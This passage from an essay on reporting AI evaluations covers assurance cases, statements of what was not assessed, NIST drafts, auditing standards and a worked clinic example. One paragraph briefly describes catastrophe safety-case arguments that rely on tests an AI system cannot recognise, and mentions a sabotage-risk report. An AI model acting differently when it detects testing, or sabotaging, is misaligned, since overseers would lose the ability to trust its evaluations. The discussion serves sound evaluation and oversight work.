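Some philosophers would object to a trust score even if everyone agreed on the weights. They distinguish trusting another party to do something from merely relying on it. In Annette Baier's 1986 example, Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never taken on responsibility for telling them the time. On this view, a dental practice can rely on its AI assistant but can't trust it, because the assistant has no commitments. The practice can trust the supplier, which made promises and can answer for them.

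If people call the assistant trustworthy, they may blame it for a mistake and forget to ask who decided to sell or use it. A single score also can't describe every user's relation to the assistant, since a patient with a friend to check its advice depends on it less than one who lives alone.

Engineers can reply that they use "trustworthy" only to summarise how reliable a system is in certain respects, and that people can call a bridge trustworthy without thinking it has commitments. The ISO/IEC definition supports this use, since it applies to products and data as well as organisations, though its reference to stakeholders keeps part of the relational sense of trust. NIST's 2021 draft also distinguishes a system that deserves trust from one that users happen to trust. A survey can estimate how many patients trust the assistant, but they might trust one that doesn't deserve it.

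The reply works if readers understand "trustworthy" in this narrow sense. But then the word adds no information to the separate results for accuracy, privacy and so on, and anyone who combines those results into one score still has to justify the weights.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries often use an assurance case instead of a total score. An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to one claim about a particular system in a particular use. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. The author states the claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each, so that a reader can challenge any step.

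The dental practice's supplier might claim that fewer than 3% of adult callers will end up with a wrong date in the diary, as long as a receptionist checks the entries and the language model stays the same. The table sets out the argument, with strengths on the four-level scale.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets at most 8% of dates wrong | It got 470 of 500 recorded calls right | Estimated |
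| The receptionist corrects at least 69% of wrong dates | She corrected 40 of 50 planted errors | Estimated |
| The planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones | The practice copied them from real mistakes | Indicated |
| Future calls will resemble the recorded ones | The practice expects no new kinds of patient | Indicated |

If the assistant gets 8% of dates wrong and the receptionist misses 31% of those, both the pessimistic ends of their margins, 2.5% of dates remain wrong, which is below the 3% in the claim. The argument needs no weights because every part of it bears on the same claim. A good privacy score can't make up for the receptionist no longer checking. The argument also shows when the practice should stop relying on the claim, for instance if it starts treating children.

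In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to the risk of catastrophe. They described four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try although it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first depends on good elicitation, and the third on tests that the system can't recognise or ways of reading its motives, so both arguments share the problems of those methods. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was an argument of this general type. METR could accept its conclusion and still identify the weak steps, which would have been impossible with a single safety score.

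Assurance cases have failed badly. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. One remedy is to pay a second team to argue the opposite. Another is outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies.

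Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If an argument depends on all ten of its steps and a reader is 95% sure of each, she should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion, assuming her doubts are independent. Most steps don't come with a figure like 95%, so readers have to judge whether the whole argument is good enough, and they may disagree.

A supplier can also pick a claim that is easy to support. The case about dates doesn't cover the assistant's advice on a swollen jaw, but a brochure that mentions "a full assurance case" may lead buyers to think it does. A buyer comparing 20 products also can't easily rank 20 arguments for 20 different claims. The practice can reduce both problems by writing its own claim and asking every supplier to argue for it.

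## How to report what was not assessed

Readers of any evaluation report tend to assume the best about whatever it leaves out. Evaluators can prevent this by including a statement of coverage, which states what they assessed, how strong each result is and what they did not assess.

### How reports imply coverage they lack

A test's title is often broader than what the test covers, as when a test of the model alone appears under the heading "Security". Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gives results for a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that readers can't tell whether these questions test recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan. One sample question, with any dangerous details removed, would have made this much clearer.

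Readers may also take a missing result as a pass. A buyer who sees good scores for accuracy, speed and privacy may not notice that fairness is missing from the table, or may assume there was nothing to report. A missing comparison can also mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test.

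Readers can easily mistake a test's failure to find a problem for evidence that there is none. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its model o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the older o1, which could suggest that o3 was no better at this work. But OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer to pick per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

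Readers can also misread a report of "no evidence" when the sample was small. Suppose a supplier tries 50 urgent messages and reports that it "found no evidence" that its assistant ignores emergencies. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 6%. Apollo Research avoided this kind of misreading by declining to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### What published reports leave out

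Someone has to decide what a report should contain before anyone can count such omissions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria include whether the developer gives the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the uncertainty of the score.

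Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. Seven criteria were unmet for every test. No company gave an example question or full details of how it had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

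None of the companies stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion, either. This may be the most serious omission, because readers can't tell how much a good result means unless they know what would have counted as a bad one. For example, a score of 94% correct dates is informative if the dental practice's supplier announced before the test that anything below 90% would be a failure, because a supplier that chooses the threshold afterwards can call almost any score a pass.

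Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published too little to compare. But all three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't trying to meet it, and their reporting may have improved since. Deciding whether a report meets a criterion also takes judgement. For most tests, two reviewers worked independently before all three reviewers settled any disagreements. The reviewers also invited the companies to object.

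McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM's 28 criteria assess the quality of the reporting, not of the tests themselves. The criteria apply only to tests that a developer ran and chose to include. A developer that leaves out human experts has to explain why, but it can get a perfect score without reporting which risks nobody tested.

### What existing rules require about gaps

The TEVV outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), comes closer to requiring a list of gaps. In NIST's view, readers need to know:

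- what the evaluators could and could not measure
- how accurate, general and uncertain the results are
- which features of the setting affected the results
- why the evaluators made their choices, such as putting one objective ahead of another.

NIST also wants evaluators to explain how far their results will still apply as time passes and conditions change.

The phrase "could not" leaves a loophole, because the dental practice's supplier might have been able to test callers with strong accents but decided not to. The requirement to explain choices partly closes it, since a supplier that skipped accents to spend more on other tests would have to say why. But the outline doesn't specify a format, so one vague sentence on the last page might be enough.

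NIST's draft on automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2) is mainly useful for limiting claims to what the tests measured. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures the intended quality directly or by proxy, and should not generalise beyond the benchmark's scope. Under this advice, the supplier would write "entered the right date in 94% of 500 recorded calls" instead of "94% accurate".

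Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes stricter limits on claims. It opposes presenting a single run as proof that a system can do a task reliably. It also calls for claims to distinguish use with a person checking from use without one, because 90% accuracy may be enough with checking but too low without it.

Such rules limit what evaluators claim from the tests they ran. They are much less useful for qualities that no benchmark in the report covers. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

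*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, has the most detailed templates. Its basic template for a model requires only the field that identifies the model, and the evaluation field is optional. A more detailed default version recommends the evaluation field and advises developers to use it to explain the limitations of their TEVV work.

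Other fields cover uses the developer knows the model is unsuitable for and limits found in its evaluations. A developer that never tested its model in Welsh could leave these fields blank, while one that tested it and got poor results would have something to report. The template could therefore make the less careful developer look better.

The templates also exclude whole systems. They cover a model's structure and its learned numbers, but not, for example, a filter that screens its answers. A dental practice buys a system, so a complete document about the model could omit most of what the practice needs to know. NIST excluded systems because researchers have studied system documentation less thoroughly, according to its earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected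 that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone fill the gap by writing a "profile" that adds fields to the templates or makes optional fields compulsory. For example, a group of hospitals could write one with a compulsory field for untested qualities, and a document without that field would not conform to the profile.

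Two industry bodies commented on NIST's TEVV outline without asking for rules on disclosing gaps. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, wanted separate guidance for general-purpose AI, a clear distinction between models and systems, and comparisons of a system's risks with those of existing tools. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight requests, including more prominence for red teaming, continuous monitoring and a common classification of severity. The omission is weak evidence that they oppose disclosure rules, because the outline already included one and neither objected to it.

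### Treating missing evidence as unresolved

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a stricter proposal that covers the decision as well as the report. It gives every important claim about a system one of four statuses. A claim is supported if the evidence is adequate for stated conditions, refuted if the evidence shows a violation, and unresolved if crucial evidence is missing or too weak. The fourth status, "not applicable", requires a written justification so that nobody can use it to hide an awkward question.

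Srivastava adds that unresolved "is not synonymous with safe". An organisation may not give a system full approval while a claim connected with severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It also may not treat the remaining risk as zero because nobody has measured it, and must either give an upper limit or openly decline to estimate it.

Applying this rigidly could block almost every useful system, because no feasible test can rule out the rarest dangerous failures. Srivastava therefore allows restricted use if there is evidence that a safeguard outside the model prevents the harm from reaching people. A clinic that can't establish how often its assistant gives dangerous advice on doses could send every question about doses to a pharmacist using a separate program, which it would then have to test.

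Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that R-BED leads to better decisions. A record can satisfy all of R-BED's rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. But the distinction between refuted and unresolved is useful even to an organisation that adopts none of the other rules, and financial auditors have long relied on a similar one.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

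International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) tells auditors what to do when they can't give a company's accounts a clean opinion. The auditor first asks whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, then whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means it affects many parts of the accounts or a very large part of them.

| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
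|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a shoe wholesaler hires an auditor in February for the financial year that ended in December. The auditor did not see the staff count the stock and has no other way to check the figure. If stock is an important but limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of an error in the stock figure. If the wholesaler has also lost most of its sales records, the accounts may still be correct, but the auditor disclaims an opinion, stating that there wasn't enough evidence to form one.

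Under ISA 705, a company also can't get a clean opinion by withholding records. If managers obstruct the audit, the auditor asks them to remove the obstacle and, if they refuse, normally tells the people who oversee them. If the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor resigns where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Much of this would carry over to AI. An evaluator could conclude that an assistant meets its requirements "except for callers with strong accents, whom nobody tested". Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer. Auditors also consider something material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and evaluators could use the same criterion to decide which gaps to mention.

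The comparison with financial auditing fails in other respects. Accounting rules specify what a complete set of accounts contains, so an auditor can see what is missing, but no equivalent list exists for AI. Auditors can also judge how much a gap matters partly by the amount of money involved, whereas an evaluator has no common unit for comparing a gap in privacy testing with a gap in accuracy testing. Finally, accounts describe a past year, while people use an evaluation to predict what a system will do next, so the evaluator's opinion needs an expiry date.

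Auditors are also better placed than AI evaluators to insist on evidence. They usually need a licence, can be sued for negligence and often have a legal right to see the company's records. AI evaluators generally depend on the developer for access. The developer may also control what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic could when METR reviewed its report on sabotage.

Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because this would contradict the disclaimer. This rule probably should not apply to AI evaluation. An evaluator who can't judge a model's motives can still usefully report its speed, as long as nobody presents the speed as a sign of good motives.

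An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to do so. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, they could report no problems even though the framework omits a serious risk. Auditors will also need a way to report missing evidence, because if they can choose only between "complies" and "does not comply", they will have to present a gap as one or the other.

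### A statement of coverage for a clinic

Suppose a clinic receives about 400 patient messages a week and wants an AI assistant to answer routine questions and forward urgent messages to a nurse. After testing the assistant, the evaluators could write the following statement.

> This statement covers version 2.3 of the message assistant, with the language model, instructions and access to records that the clinic used in November 2026. The clinic paid for the evaluation. The supplier provided a test account but did not see the test messages or this statement before publication. The evidence supports the first five claims in the table, within the limits given there. The evaluators give no opinion on the qualities marked "not assessed". They advise the clinic to send messages in languages other than English straight to its staff until someone has tested the assistant in those languages.

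| Quality | Exact claim | Method | Result (95% margin) | Strength | Expiry | Not covered, or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | It forwards at least 95% of urgent messages in English | 300 past messages that two nurses judged urgent | 294 forwarded: 98% (96–99%) | Estimated | May 2027, or a change of model or instructions | Photos, and emergencies that the text does not reveal |
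| Human oversight | The nurse opens at least 90% of forwarded messages within an hour | 100 planted messages over ten weeks | 96 opened in time: 96% (90–99%) | Estimated | May 2027, or a change of staffing | Nights and weekends |
| Accuracy | It answers at least 94% of questions about appointments and opening hours correctly | 400 past questions, with the clinic's records as reference answers | 388 correct: 97% (95–98%) | Estimated | May 2027, or a change of model or instructions | Medical questions |
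| Privacy | It can open only the logged-in patient's record | Proof about a separate access program | Holds for every request | Proved | Any change to the access program | Stolen passwords |
| Clarity | Patients find its answers clear | Questionnaire to 600 patients, of whom 120 replied | 102 of 120 agreed | Indicated | May 2027 | Whether patients understood the answers correctly |
| Other languages | It forwards urgent messages in any language | None | None | Not assessed: not attempted | None | No budget for translation; about 8% of messages |
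| Rare dangerous advice | It gives dangerous advice less than once in a million answers | None | None | Not assessed: infeasible | None | Needs 3 million answers without a failure |
| Training data | The developer did not train the model on patients' records | None | None | Not assessed: no access | None | The developer does not disclose its data |
| Ethics | It is ethical | None | None | Not assessed: undefined | None | No agreed standard for marking answers |

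The clinic should respond differently to each of the four reasons. It can pay for the test in other languages. More money won't help much with rare dangerous advice, because the clinic would need 150 years to receive 3 million messages. It should limit what the assistant can do instead. It can use the contract to demand an answer about the training data, or choose another supplier. It can replace the question about ethics with narrower ones, such as whether the assistant gives urgent appointments to the patients a named panel would choose.

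The exact claims also help readers avoid overestimating the combined result. The assistant forwards 98% of urgent messages, and the nurse opens 96% of forwarded messages within an hour, so she sees about 94% of urgent messages in time, assuming she is as quick with real messages as with planted ones. If both rates are at the low ends of their margins, she sees 86% in time. Someone who saw only "98% of urgent messages forwarded" might assume that she sees 98% of them in time. A clinic that wanted 95% would have to improve the nurse's routine as well as the assistant.

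The expiry column lets the clinic keep some results when it changes the system. Srivastava recommends recording which components each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A small change to a critical component then calls for a review of the evidence, a moderate change calls for a new test, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. If the supplier replaces the language model, the clinic can no longer rely on the result for urgent messages. The privacy proof still holds, because it concerns a separate program. Srivastava warns that many small changes can add up, so the clinic should also keep a fixed expiry date.

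### Keeping the list of gaps short

A list of every unassessed quality would be useless, and some evaluators will object that it would have no end. For example, nobody has tested whether the clinic's assistant can write sonnets or how it would perform during a power cut. Amironesei and Dunietz also warn that long documents can overwhelm readers.

Evaluators need to list an untested quality only if readers would otherwise assume the system has it or need to know about it to make a decision. A report on a clinic's AI assistant can leave out poetry, but it should mention any of the patients' languages that weren't tested, because many readers would assume the assistant works in them. Evaluators can check for such assumptions by giving a draft of the report to a few nurses, managers and patients and asking them which qualities were tested. If half of them tick "other languages" when only one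 language was tested, the list should include the untested languages.

A sentence such as "we assessed nothing else" is true and short, but the clinic can't learn from it that one message in twelve falls outside the tests. The evaluator should name each important gap and can then cover the rest with the general sentence.

A supplier that chooses which gaps to report could mention harmless ones and omit embarrassing ones. A common starting list would make this harder. For example, a buyer could require an entry for each of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, even if some entries only give a reason for not testing. The evaluators would then add gaps specific to how the system will be used. The starting list would also be incomplete, but the supplier would not have chosen what it leaves out.

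### Making candour less costly

Another objection is that suppliers lose sales by disclosing what they didn't assess. Suppose two suppliers run the same five tests and get the same results, but the first also lists four qualities that it didn't assess. A hurried buyer may prefer the second supplier because its report seems to have fewer gaps, and the first supplier will learn to leave the list out next time.

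A common template removes much of this disadvantage. If both suppliers have to fill in the same nine rows, the second supplier must also write "not assessed" four times or leave blanks that the buyer can see. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, asked NIST to require machine-readable TEVV results, which would also make it easier to search many reports for missing entries. Businesses have their own reasons to accept templates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) suggested in comments on NIST's documentation outline that public documentation could benefit from more standardisation, and Amironesei and Dunietz report that many companies expect standard documents to save time and effort.

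Buyers with enough influence can require a reporting template in their contracts, but a small clinic usually can't. A legal duty to report would also cover suppliers that no buyer can pressure. It should apply to untested qualities as well as bad results, because suppliers that must disclose only their failures are safest not looking for any. Requiring them to list what they didn't test would reveal what they left out.

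A legal duty to report what was not assessed can produce empty phrases. A supplier's lawyers might write that "performance may vary across languages", which is true of nearly every system and doesn't show whether anyone tested this one. The clinic's table leaves less room for this because it uses exact claims and four fixed reasons. A supplier that writes "infeasible" about a test its competitors have run will struggle to defend the entry.

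Some gaps are dangerous to publish. If a developer announces that nobody has tested its safeguards against requests in a certain rare language, attackers will know where to start. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends openness by default but accepts that evaluators should withhold details that would help attackers. It also suggests giving trusted bodies, such as governments, more detail than the public. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive information to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. A developer could handle a dangerous gap in the same way, by including a row in the public statement that is marked "not assessed, details withheld" and names the body that has seen the details.
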